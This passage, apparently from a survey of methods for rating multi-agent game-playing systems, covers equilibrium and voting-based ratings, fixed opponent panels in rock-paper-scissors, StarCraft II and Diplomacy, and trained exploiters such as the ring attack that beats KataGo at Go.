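Equilibrium ratings can also cover games with many players, if the players may coordinate. In *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) model this coordination as a referee who draws a line-up of agents at random from a known distribution and tells each player which agent to use. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would do better by deciding in advance to ignore the referee and always use one agent of their own choice. These conditions are linear, so such distributions are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria. Marris and colleagues pick the one with the highest entropy and rate each agent by its average payoff in the line-ups that include it.

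Coordination can change the ratings a great deal. In a standard example, two people want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Each gets 3 points if they go together to their own favourite, 2 if they go together to the other concert, and 0 if they go alone. In one Nash equilibrium, both choose at random and often miss each other, so Bach and Stravinsky each rate 1.2. If a referee instead sends both to Bach half the time and both to Stravinsky the other half, then for the person who prefers Bach, the rating rises to 3 for Bach and 2 for Stravinsky. The Diplomacy agents that had to match their orders to attack a third player faced a similar problem.

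Marris and colleagues also rated the clubs of the English Premier League from their 2018/19 results, as if each club were an agent. Liverpool was strong against everyone except Manchester City. Manchester City drew with several clubs, including three that beat one another in a cycle (Chelsea beat Crystal Palace, Crystal Palace beat Leicester and Leicester beat Chelsea). All the clubs in this group tied for the top rating, including Leicester and Crystal Palace, which finished mid-table. Marris and colleagues regard this grouping as a merit, since a rating should not separate agents that beat one another in a cycle. The rating is useful for finding which opponents a strong player must prepare for, but it is a poor way to decide who had the best season.

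An agent that the referee never uses appears in no line-ups, so it has no average payoff and therefore no rating. Marris and colleagues avoid this by loosening the equilibrium slightly, which gives every line-up at least a small probability.

Copies can still shift ratings of this kind, because an extra copy changes which distribution has the highest entropy. *Deviation Ratings* offers a solution that works for any number of players. It rates an agent by how much a seat would gain, on average, by ignoring the referee and always using that agent:

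rating of agent a = average over the referee's line-ups of (payoff if the seat uses a − payoff as assigned)

In an equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another agent. The method looks for the distribution that makes the largest such gain as small as possible, then fixes the ratings of the agents whose gain equals that minimum. It repeats this step for the remaining agents until every agent has a rating. Adding a copy of an agent changes no ratings, because the copy adds only a condition that the original already imposes. In a two-player zero-sum game, the result equals Nash averaging apart from a constant.

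One illustration is a variant of rock, paper, scissors in which both players lose 8 points if they choose the same option. The three options still beat one another in a cycle, but by different amounts. A fourth entrant mixes the three in the proportions of the game's Nash equilibrium. Plain averages put rock first, at −2.2, and the equilibrium mixture third, at −2.6. Deviation ratings give all four entrants the same score, about −0.03.

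The researchers also used the ratings to select agents. They began with eight random policies per player and, in each round, replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random policies. Both plain averages and deviation ratings brought the population closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings did so in a general-sum game. The experiment covered only one game of each type, so it is weak evidence about training in general, but it shows that the choice of rating can affect which agents stay in the population.

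### Each game as a ballot

α-Rank orderings from 400 different games can't simply be averaged, because payoffs in one game have no common scale with payoffs in another. Li and colleagues treated each game's ordering as a ballot and looked for ratings that contradicted as few of the ballots' pairwise preferences as possible. The ratings run from 0 to 1000, but nearly all the algorithms ended up between 490 and 510, which is why the percentages above are easier to read.

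Lanctot and colleagues had already proposed voting as a general way to evaluate agents. Each game or task is treated as a vote that ranks the agents that took part, and the evaluator chooses a voting rule based on its guarantees. Some rules always elect an agent that wins a majority against each rival, if one exists. Others guarantee that if two separate sets of ballots elect the same winner, the combined set will too. No deterministic rule can offer both guarantees.

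Maximal lotteries, the method Lanctot and colleagues favour, offers both because its winner may be a random mixture. For each pair of agents, it takes the number of ballots that rank the first above the second and subtracts the number that rank the second above the first. It then finds a Nash equilibrium of the table of differences, much as Nash averaging does with log-odds. Copies of an agent do not affect the outcome. To rank all the agents, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and repeat the calculation, as the spinning-top study did to sort agents into layers.

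Lanctot and colleagues tested voting on 31,049 seven-player games of Diplomacy that 52,958 people played online between 2008 and 2019. The players in each game were ranked by their final number of supply centres. Elo had to split each game into 21 pairwise results, whereas a voting rule could use the whole ranking as one ballot. In each of 50 trials, the methods learned from 28,049 games and predicted the order of the players in the other 3,000. The error was the number of pairs of players placed in the wrong order.

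Two voting rules, Copeland's rule and approval voting, had significantly lower error than Elo. Copeland's rule scores players by how many rivals they beat in a majority of head-to-head comparisons, and approval voting gives a point to everyone who finishes in the top two or three. The Borda count, which gives points for every place in the order, did significantly worse than Elo, so the choice of rule matters as much as the decision to use voting. The dataset averages only about four games per person, so the result is more relevant to ranking large groups of strangers than to ranking ten agents that can play thousands of games each.

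Ballots omit the margin of victory. A player who finishes with 17 supply centres against 1 gets the same place as one who finishes with 9 against 8. In a contest where the score matters, such as a simulated market, this may leave out too much information. The organisers of the Concordia contest, in which language-model agents meet unfamiliar partners, ranked the entrants by several of these voting rules.

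### How many line-ups, and how many games

Nash averaging, α-Rank and the referee-based ratings all need a full payoff table, which grows quickly with the number of seats. If copies of an agent may play together, n agents can fill k identical seats in (n + k − 1)! / (k! (n − 1)!) ways. If the seats differ, as the seven powers in Diplomacy do, there are n^k line-ups.

| Agents | Seats | Line-ups, identical seats | Line-ups, different seats |
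|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 136 | 256 |
| 16 | 4 | 3,876 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 7 | 11,440 | 10,000,000 |

At 1,000 games per line-up, evaluating 16 agents in a four-player game takes 3.9 million games, and evaluating ten agents in a seven-player game takes 11.4 million even if the seats are identical. This could be feasible for Exploding Kittens or Gin Rummy agents. At the speed of the Gin Rummy test, 600 games in two minutes, 11.4 million games take about 26 days on one machine. A full table for the 52,958 Diplomacy players would have more than 10^33 entries. Voting doesn't need a full table because it can use whatever games people have already played.

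Rowland and colleagues studied how many games a confident α-Rank ordering requires. In the limit of strong selection, the ordering is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if every line-up plays more than

8 × (M/Δ)² × ln(2LK/δ)

games. M is the largest possible payoff, Δ is the smallest difference in payoff that a seat can get by switching agents, L is the number of line-ups with seats told apart, and K is the number of players. For ten agents in a two-player game with payoffs between −1 and 1, and a 10% chance of error, a smallest difference of 0.1 (5 percentage points of win rate) calls for about 6,600 games per line-up. A smallest difference of 0.02 calls for about 166,000.

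This bound covers the worst case. In tests on ten simulated football agents and on three-player Kuhn poker, about 1,000 games per line-up gave reasonably accurate scores at moderate selection strength. Rowland and colleagues reduced the number of games further by playing more only where a comparison was still unclear, and stopping once the two margins of error no longer overlapped. In randomly generated two-player games, looser versions of this stopping rule needed roughly a tenth as many games as the strict ones and still made few errors. The football agents were harder to rate, with 900 comparisons required, and the strict versions used all 100,000 games allowed.

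Copies also cause a problem here. Two identical agents have identical payoffs, and no procedure of this type is certain to stop when two payoffs are exactly equal, so Rowland and colleagues exclude such cases. They also show how to convert the margins of error in the payoff table into a range for each α-Rank score. These ranges show which places in the ranking are in doubt.

### Who was admitted

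Even with an exact table, equilibrium ratings may use very little of it. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight learning agents on 54 Atari video games, treating the games as opponents. The equilibrium put all its weight on four games. When the researchers added a random player and a human, the equilibrium again used four games, but only Breakout was in both sets. The human joined the tie for first place, and one of the learned agents dropped out of it. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives the evaluator no control over the weights and can't distinguish between opponents unless some agent in the population responds to the difference.

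Adding copies of an agent doesn't change Nash averaging's ratings, but adding a new kind of agent can. If the population contains only the invented agents A and B, and A beats B 90% of the time, Nash averaging gives A 0 and B −2.2. When C enters, B moves above A, even though the results between A and B haven't changed. Ten more copies of C would then change nothing. Ratings from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same opponents.

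## Experiments with a fixed population of opponents

Some researchers publish a fixed set of opponents and test every new agent against it, so that results from different studies are comparable. Agents may train against any opponents, and "population" here means only those used in the test.

### Forty-three bots and a thousand throws

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) built such a test from rock, paper, scissors in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*. A game lasts 1,000 throws. The winner of each throw gets +1 and the loser gets −1, so a game's return lies between −1,000 and +1,000.

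The opponents are 43 bots from two competitions that Darse Billings ran around 2000. Some are very simple. Rockbot always plays rock, Copybot plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's last throw, and Pibot plays a fixed sequence derived from the digits of pi. Iocaine Powder, which won the first competition, makes several predictions of the opponent's next throw, derives six counter-strategies from each, and plays whichever has worked best so far. Greenberg, which won the second, adds more predictors.

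The Nash equilibrium is to throw each option at random a third of the time. Nobody can beat a player who does this, but that player beats nobody either. To win, an agent has to find a pattern in its opponent's throws and act on it, which puts a pattern into its own throws for someone else to find. Lanctot and colleagues therefore use two measures:

average return = the agent's mean return against the 43 bots

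worst loss = the highest mean return that any of the 43 bots gets against the agent

The aggregate score is the average return minus the worst loss, or "within-population exploitability". Each pair of bots played 1,000 games.

| Bot | Average return | Worst loss | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.00 | 5.01 | 250.00 |
| Phasenbott | 232.25 | 111.71 | 120.54 |
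| Halbot | 212.43 | 176.23 | 36.20 |
| Russrocker4 | 172.33 | 529.75 | −357.42 |
| Randbot (random throws) | 0.23 | 1.20 | −0.96 |
| Rockbot | −610.12 | 1,000.00 | −1,610.12 |

Russrocker4 looks strong by average return alone, yet one of the other bots beats it by 530 points a game. Randbot looks better than Greenberg by worst loss alone, although it beats no other bot. Randbot's worst loss of 1.20 is also consistent with chance. The return from a game of random throws has a standard deviation of about 26, so each 1,000-game average has a standard error of about 0.8, and the largest of 43 such averages would be near 2 by chance.

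Greenberg does well on both measures. Its worst opponent wins fewer than four more throws than it loses in every thousand.

The aggregate score gives the two measures equal weight, though Lanctot and colleagues say the weights could change with the purpose of the test. The weighting affects the middle of the ranking. Randbot is 17th, ahead of Marble, which has an average return of 149 and a worst loss of 241, but Marble would be ahead if the worst loss counted half as much.

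### Learned agents against the same bots

Lanctot and colleagues tested several kinds of learning agent. Hennes, Li and colleagues (*Code-Space Response Oracles*, 2026) tested newer kinds on the same bots. The table combines the best result for each kind.

| Agent | Trained against the 43 bots? | Average return | Worst loss | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopRL | yes | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
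| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | no | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | no | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | no | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Q-learning, remembering 10 throws | no | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| Regularized Nash Dynamics | no | −10 to −5 | 20 to 40 | −50 to −25 |
| PSRO with neural networks | no | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |

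Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each situation and picks the best. The 2023 study printed the Q-learning agent's aggregate score as 8.10, which would have made it the best of the basic learning methods but doesn't follow from its average return and worst loss. Hennes and colleagues give the corrected score as −9.1. In the same tests, a uniformly random player had an average return of 0 and a worst loss of 9.3, so the agent was no better than random. With ten throws of memory, there are about 3.5 billion possible situations, more than the agent could have visited in up to a million training games, so it probably learned little about most of them.

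Regularized Nash Dynamics trains agents towards an equilibrium, and its results are also close to those of random play. Contextual regret minimisation does much better because it keeps adapting during the game. It compares a few simple rules based on the last throw and shifts towards those that would have scored best.

Chinchilla and Gemma are language models that received no training for this game. The prompt contained the throws so far, the model predicted the opponent's next throw, and the agent played the throw that beats it. The average return is not enough to judge an agent. Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters averaged 198.6, almost the same as the 201.0 of the version with 70 billion, but its worst loss was 165.4, against 45.8 for the larger model.

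The large model earned about two thirds of its average return from six very predictable bots, including Rockbot and Copybot, winning between 846 and 1,000 points a game against each. It lost on average to both Greenberg and Iocaine Powder. The benchmark counts all 43 bots equally because taking advantage of weak players is part of what it tests, whereas a rating method such as Nash averaging would give little or no weight to games against bots like Rockbot.

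PopRL's high score is a different kind of result, because PopRL trained against the 43 bots themselves, as well as against a second learning copy of itself. Its score measures how well it plays opponents it knows. Lanctot and colleagues measured the advantage of knowing the opponents with IMPALA, a reinforcement learning method that PopRL builds on. Trained and tested on all 43 bots, IMPALA reached an average return of about 220. Trained on 33 bots and tested on the other ten, it averaged only 120 to 130 across 50 different splits. That is still well above zero, so much of what it learned carried over to bots it had not trained against.

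Hennes and colleagues kept the 43 bots out of training. Their method has Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly write a program to beat an equilibrium mixture of the programs it has already written. The comparison method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), does the same with trained neural networks. The programs won far more than the networks. The variant of the method with the most thorough search had a smaller worst loss (25.2) than the variant in the table, but an average return of only 50.5. As the mixture fills with strong programs, caution helps more in beating it than the ability to exploit weak players.

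None of the agents in the two studies matched Greenberg's aggregate score.

### A reference panel for StarCraft II

In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) used a much smaller population for a much larger game. Their agents learned StarCraft II only from recordings of human games. The researchers then tested them against seven opponents: one of the game's built-in bots and six reference agents of their own. They reported an Elo rating and a worst-case measure called robustness. Their formula defines robustness as 1 minus the lowest win rate against any opponent, but the reported values fit the lowest win rate itself, so higher is better.

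| Agent | Win rate against the built-in bot | Lowest win rate on the panel | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised with search | 95% | 50% | 1578 |
| Offline Actor-Critic | 98% | 43% | 1548 |
| Fine-tuned Behavior Cloning | 95% | 36% | 1485 |
| Behavior Cloning | 88% | 25% | 1380 |
| AlphaStar Final (2019) | 100% | 100% | 2968 |

The top three agents have nearly the same win rate against the built-in bot, and the one with the highest rate is not the best of them. Their results against the panel differ clearly. The best agent belongs to the panel, so its 50% is probably its result against itself.

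AlphaStar Final, the 2019 agent that had also learned by playing, beat every member of the panel in every game, so the test could no longer measure its strength. Mathieu and colleagues point out that Elo is undefined for an agent that wins every game, and that researchers would then have to add stronger opponents. Adding them would start a new scale.

### Seven seats drawn at random

Diplomacy needs a different procedure because seven players share a board. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues tested each new agent by adding it to a population of eight baseline agents and filling every seat at random from all nine, allowing repeats. They discarded games in which the new agent had no seat and ran 1,000 games for each test.

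The draw gives the new agent at least one seat in about 56% of games. In roughly a third of those it has two or more, so it sometimes plays against copies of itself as well as many different mixtures of the other agents. Games use sum-of-squares scoring, so a typical agent gets about one seventh (14.3%).

Bakhtin and colleagues preferred testing agents against a fixed population of opponents to head-to-head matches, partly because an agent can be specialised. One trained to beat an imitation of human players may do very well against imitations and worse against other opponents, so its result against an earlier agent is weak evidence of its strength.

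The other reason is that two equally well-trained agents can each score poorly among copies of the other, as the two training runs of DORA did. The runs may differ only in their conventions. A varied population makes it less likely that a single set of conventions decides the score.

| Agent | Score against the population |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | 20% |
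| BRBot | 18% |
| DORA | 13% |
| SearchBot | 7% |

Each score has a standard error of about one percentage point. The Diplodocus agents learned by self-play, with a penalty for moving too far from a model of human play. BRBot is a specialist of the type described above.

The population favours some agents over others. All eight baselines use a model that imitates human players, so an agent such as DORA, which learned without human games, has to fit in with conventions it never saw. Five of the eight also use the same planning method as Diplodocus. But this advantage can't fully explain the population scores, because the results against people were similar. In games with six humans and one agent, Diplodocus-High scored 27%, Diplodocus-Low 26%, BRBot 23% and DORA 13%, with standard errors of three to four points. In the population test, the same agents scored 28%, 29%, 18% and 13%.

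### Comparing methods and not lucky runs

Because results vary with the random seed, *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Wellman, 2024) proposes a way to compare training methods rather than single runs. Each method becomes a strategy in a larger game, the meta-game, and choosing a method means playing an agent from a randomly chosen run of that method.

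The procedure has five steps:

1. Train every method with several seeds.
2. For each method, draw as many runs as it has, at random and with repeats allowed, and treat the method as an even mixture of the runs drawn.
3. Build the payoff table between these mixtures.
4. Compute the statistics of interest from the table, such as each method's average payoff.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and report how much the statistics vary.

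Redrawing from the same data in this way is called bootstrapping. Suppose nine of a method's ten runs average 5 points and one lucky run averages 10. A researcher who published only the best run would report 10. The resampled average is 5.5, with a standard error of about 0.5. The lucky run is missing from 35% of the draws and appears several times in others, so the spread of the averages shows how much the method's score depends on it. The payoff table also includes games between different runs of the same method, so a method whose runs can't play with one another gets a lower score.

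Li and Wellman applied this to 17 methods with ten seeds each. They played every pair of agents 20,000 times, about 578 million games in total, and then resampled a million payoff tables.

The game was a negotiation called Deal or No Deal. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pool of three kinds of goods. Each player values the goods differently, doesn't know the other's values, and would get 10 points for the whole pool. If they never agree, both get nothing. In one version, the players have ten rounds and there is no penalty for delay. In the other, each round has a 12.5% chance of ending the game and reduces the value of any deal by 6.5%.

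Their main measure, regret, uses a Nash equilibrium of the table. A given method's regret is the best payoff that any method earns against the equilibrium mixture, minus the given method's own payoff against it, so 0 is the best possible value. With the highest-entropy equilibrium, this is essentially Nash averaging.

| Method | Regret, free delay | Average payoff, free delay | Regret, costly delay |
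|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized Nash Dynamics with search | 0.002 ± 0.020 | 6.16 | 0.000 |
| Gumbel search | 0.010 ± 0.046 | 6.22 | 0.005 |
| Regularized Nash Dynamics | 0.045 ± 0.043 | 5.98 | 0.045 |
| AlphaZero-style search | 0.092 ± 0.023 | 6.07 | 0.075 |
| Independent PPO with search | 0.480 ± 0.062 | 6.09 | 0.450 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 1.116 ± 0.096 | 5.80 | 0.360 |
| Tough (a fixed rule that never accepts an offer) | 1.801 ± 0.093 | 4.02 | 4.542 |

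The same four methods took the top four places in both versions, in the same order, though the margins of error are too wide to separate the top two. Three of the four search during play, looking ahead through possible continuations before each move. Every method did better with search. The policy learned with Regularized Nash Dynamics was strong even without search, although the method was designed for zero-sum games and had done no better than random play in rock, paper, scissors.

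Average payoff against a fixed population can be misleading, as in rock, paper, scissors. When combined with search, independent PPO, a standard method in which two networks learn by playing each other, ranked third of 17 by average payoff but eighth by regret. Li and Wellman attribute such differences to success against weak strategies that a sensible opponent would never use.

An agent's rank also depends on the version of the game. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with partners of many skill levels, rose from 14th place to sixth when delay reduced payoffs. Li and Wellman suggest that its agents reach agreement often, which is worth more in that version.

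Ten seeds are enough to show when a method's results depend on one lucky run, but they can miss rarer behaviour. If one run in a hundred learns something disastrous, ten runs will contain no example of it about 90% of the time, and in that case resampling the ten runs cannot reveal it.

### Opponents seen and unseen

In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared agents' results against a fixed panel of opponents with their results in direct matches against each other. They had language models write and repeatedly rewrite strategies for a capture-the-flag game between two teams of three boats. They compared three systems for doing this, FAMOU (their own), ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, each with two language models, and ran each of the six combinations three times.

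The benchmark consisted of 20 games against each of ten opponents. The systems could practise against five of the opponents but not the other five. The table gives the win rates with the stronger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| System | Against the five familiar opponents | Against the five unfamiliar ones | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74% | 62% | 68% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% | 56% |
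| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% | 50% |

ShinkaEvolve would have come first if only the familiar opponents had counted. The unfamiliar ones may have been harder, but every system faced the same ten, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why ShinkaEvolve fell by 44 points and FAMOU by 13. FAMOU adds its own best strategies to the set of practice opponents as it goes and gives extra weight to the hardest opponent. This probably helped, but FAMOU's method also uses more computation, and the systems had the same number of rounds but different computing budgets.

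The researchers then played the best strategies from the six combinations against one another in 1,800 games. FAMOU with DeepSeek-V4-Flash won 70% of its games on average, which confirmed its first place. Lower in the ranking, OpenEvolve beat ShinkaEvolve in their direct matches with the same language model, although it had the lower benchmark score. Each pairing played 60 games in each direction, so the margin of error for one direction is about 13 points. This makes the reversal weaker evidence than the 44-point fall.

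Small samples caused a more serious problem during the search. In preliminary tests, ranking strategies by three games per opponent gave an order almost unrelated to the one from 20 to 40 games (a rank correlation of 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A system that keeps the winners of three games is therefore selecting mostly for luck. In single-run trials with the other language model, removing the longer evaluations hurt FAMOU more than removing either of its other two additions.

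### Weaknesses that no member exploits

Pibot is the simplest example of how a fixed population can miss a weakness. It plays the same sequence in every game, so an opponent programmed with that sequence would win all 1,000 throws. None of the other 42 bots has the sequence, and the most any of them wins against Pibot is 81 points a game. Pibot finishes 18th of 43, just below the random player.

Lanctot and colleagues measured the gap for the whole population by training eight learning agents against each bot separately and recording the best result. The best learning agent won 420 points a game on average, while the best attacker among the 43 bots won 316, about 75% as much. The 420 figure is a lower bound, since a better attacker might win more.

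The StarCraft II panel has the same limit. Mathieu and colleagues note that an equilibrium strategy would get the best possible robustness score if the panel contained every strategy in the game, but their panel contained only seven. A high worst-case score on a panel therefore rules out only the weaknesses that its members can exploit.

In a game with as many possible strategies as Pokémon, a fixed population of opponents can leave out almost all the strategies that matter. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon battles, rated its agents by Elo and then trained a new opponent against the top-rated agent in each of four settings. After three million training steps, all four new opponents won about 100% of their games.

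## Experiments that train an opponent to beat one agent

The Pokémon opponents that won about 100% of their battles were exploiters, and their win rates served as estimates of the frozen agents' exploitability.

### The formula and an example

In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a policy is:

exploitability = (average payoff of the best response against the policy) − v

Here v is the payoff the best response's seat gets when both sides play a Nash equilibrium. In a game with identical seats, v is 0, and a policy with zero exploitability does not lose on average to any opponent.

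Suppose a player throws rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always makes the same throw gets these results:

| Opponent always throws | Wins | Loses | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

Any other plan earns a weighted average of these three numbers, so always throwing paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.1, or 100 points over 1,000 throws. Exploitability is 0 for a player who throws each option a third of the time and 1 for a player who always throws rock.

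### Exact answers in small games

Because the agent is frozen, finding the best response to it is a single-player problem in which the agent's moves are treated as chance events. In a small game, a computer can solve this problem by working backwards. It finds the best action at each final decision, replaces that decision with the action's value, and repeats until it reaches the start of the game.

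Hidden cards complicate this, because the opponent has to choose one action without knowing which hand the agent holds. The calculation weights each possible hand by how likely the agent is to have played it that way. In two-player Kuhn poker, each player puts one chip in the pot and is dealt one card from a three-card deck of jack, queen and king. Suppose the agent always bets one chip with the king and bluffs with the jack a third of the time. If the opponent holds the queen and faces a bet, the agent has the king three times in four. Compared with folding, calling then earns an average of 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0 chips, so the two are equally good. If the agent bluffs half the time, the chance of a jack rises to one third, and calling earns an average of a third of a chip more than folding.

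Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, point out that exploitability can be computed exactly for Kuhn poker and for Leduc Hold'em, a slightly larger poker game. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, report exploitability for Leduc and for small board games in which the players can't see each other's moves. For the far larger games of Battleship and two-player Texas Hold'em, they report average payoffs in direct matches instead.

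### Estimates in large games

In a large game, researchers train an exploiter against the agent and report how much it wins. This result is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because no exploiter can do better than the best response. A high win rate proves that the agent has a weakness, but a low one may only mean that the exploiter was weak or trained too briefly.

Researchers usually report how much computation went into training the exploiter compared with its victim, because with enough computing power anyone could train a better player than the frozen agent, and that player's wins would be weak evidence of particular flaws.

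*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that, instead of training an opponent, searches for game situations in which an agent plays badly. This is faster and works with any type of agent, but a real opponent may not be able to bring about the situations it finds.

### Simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to beat agents that control simulated robots in two-player contests, including a penalty shoot-out and a fight in a round arena. Other researchers had trained these agents in pairs for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, with each agent playing randomly chosen old versions of the other. The new opponents trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

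In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line that another humanoid defends. The exploiter won 86% of these games as the defender, compared with 47% for a normal defender. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner fell over or failed to get past. When the researchers hid the defender's position from the runner, the runner did much better against the exploiter. This suggests that the exploiter, which rarely blocked the way, won mainly by affecting what the runner observed.

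These victims played below human level, so their weakness might have reflected a general lack of skill.

### KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested that explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with look-ahead search, measured in "visits" per move. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

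The exploiter could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training, the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The exploiter began with a random network and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the latest version with more and more search.

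The first exploiter won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the exploiter was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a move could still change the result, this exploiter lost all 1,000 of its games against KataGo.

A second exploiter, trained against the repaired KataGo with about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, drew KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

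| KataGo's search per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows come from KataGo without the passing repair, and their margins of error are more than 10 points because each row covers only 50 games. Even so, search alone is not a practical defence, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home computers.

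The exploiter beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a cycle. This is consistent with the spinning-top hypothesis, under which cycles become rare among strong players, because the exploiter is not strong in general. However, it shows that a highly ranked agent can still lose to a weak specialist.

Several hand-written attacks worked poorly against the repaired KataGo. A researcher who had stopped there could have concluded that the repair was sufficient.

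People could copy the ring attack. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the exploiter's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others later used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. The general idea the expert had learned transferred to other programs much better than the exploiter itself, which won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without having trained on either.

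### Whether the defences held

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions in which the ring attack was under way to start 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original exploiter won none of 50 games against a new version playing with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter further, adding about 50% to its training computation, and it won 47% of 400 games against that version playing with 4,096 visits.

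Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In the second, they trained KataGo and an exploiter in turn for nine rounds, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against the latest exploiter. For the third, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which judges a position through local patterns. With heavy search, the new program reached roughly the level of the top human players.

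They trained new exploiters against each defended program:

| Defended program | New attack | Search per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 visits | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring attack, ninth exploiter | 65,536 visits | 42% |
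| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring attack, fresh exploiter | 512 visits | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring attack, fresh exploiter | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 visits | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason. A rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing, so a dead group of the exploiter's stones comes back to life.

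The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's success rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. But every defended program still lost to some version of the ring attack, although a human who knows the trick can easily avoid it. The variants look almost alike to people, but what KataGo learned about one did not reliably help it against the next.

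The nine rounds also show why a failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is secure. The exploiters from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the KataGo versions that were their training opponents, but the ninth exploiter beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier exploiters had got stuck in training.

Training KataGo to block known attacks took little computation. Finding those attacks took 18 times as much, which limited how many KataGo could learn from.

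Go players still discuss the weakness. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the strongest Go programs by deliberately playing in a confused way, even after giving them nine stones, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke gave no game records or program versions, so the remark is only weak evidence about current programs. People remain far behind in ordinary play. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, and Korean commentators had expected Shin to lose, as 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

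### Fighting games

Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest that training against a population might produce more robust agents than plain self-play. Zihan Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (2026), tests this idea in the fighting game Street Fighter II by comparing five ways of training two players against each other. All five started from an agent that had learned only against the game's built-in opponent.

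League training, the method behind AlphaStar, keeps exploiters in the training population to find the main agent's weaknesses. Fictitious self-play trains an agent against an even mixture of its opponent's earlier versions. The other methods are independent PPO, a two-timescale version in which one side learns more slowly, and PSRO. After training, a new exploiter was trained to beat the highest-rated agent from each method. The table gives the exploiters' win rates, averaged over three seeds, against agents on the left and right sides of the screen.

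| Training method | Best Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | not given | 99% / 99% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Independent PPO | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

None of the five methods came close to producing an agent with no weakness, which would hold its exploiter to 50% on this scale. League training lowered the exploiter's win rate from 99% to 94%. Independent PPO did about as well with about a fourteenth as many training steps. Most differences between the methods are no larger than the variation between seeds, which reaches 5 points.

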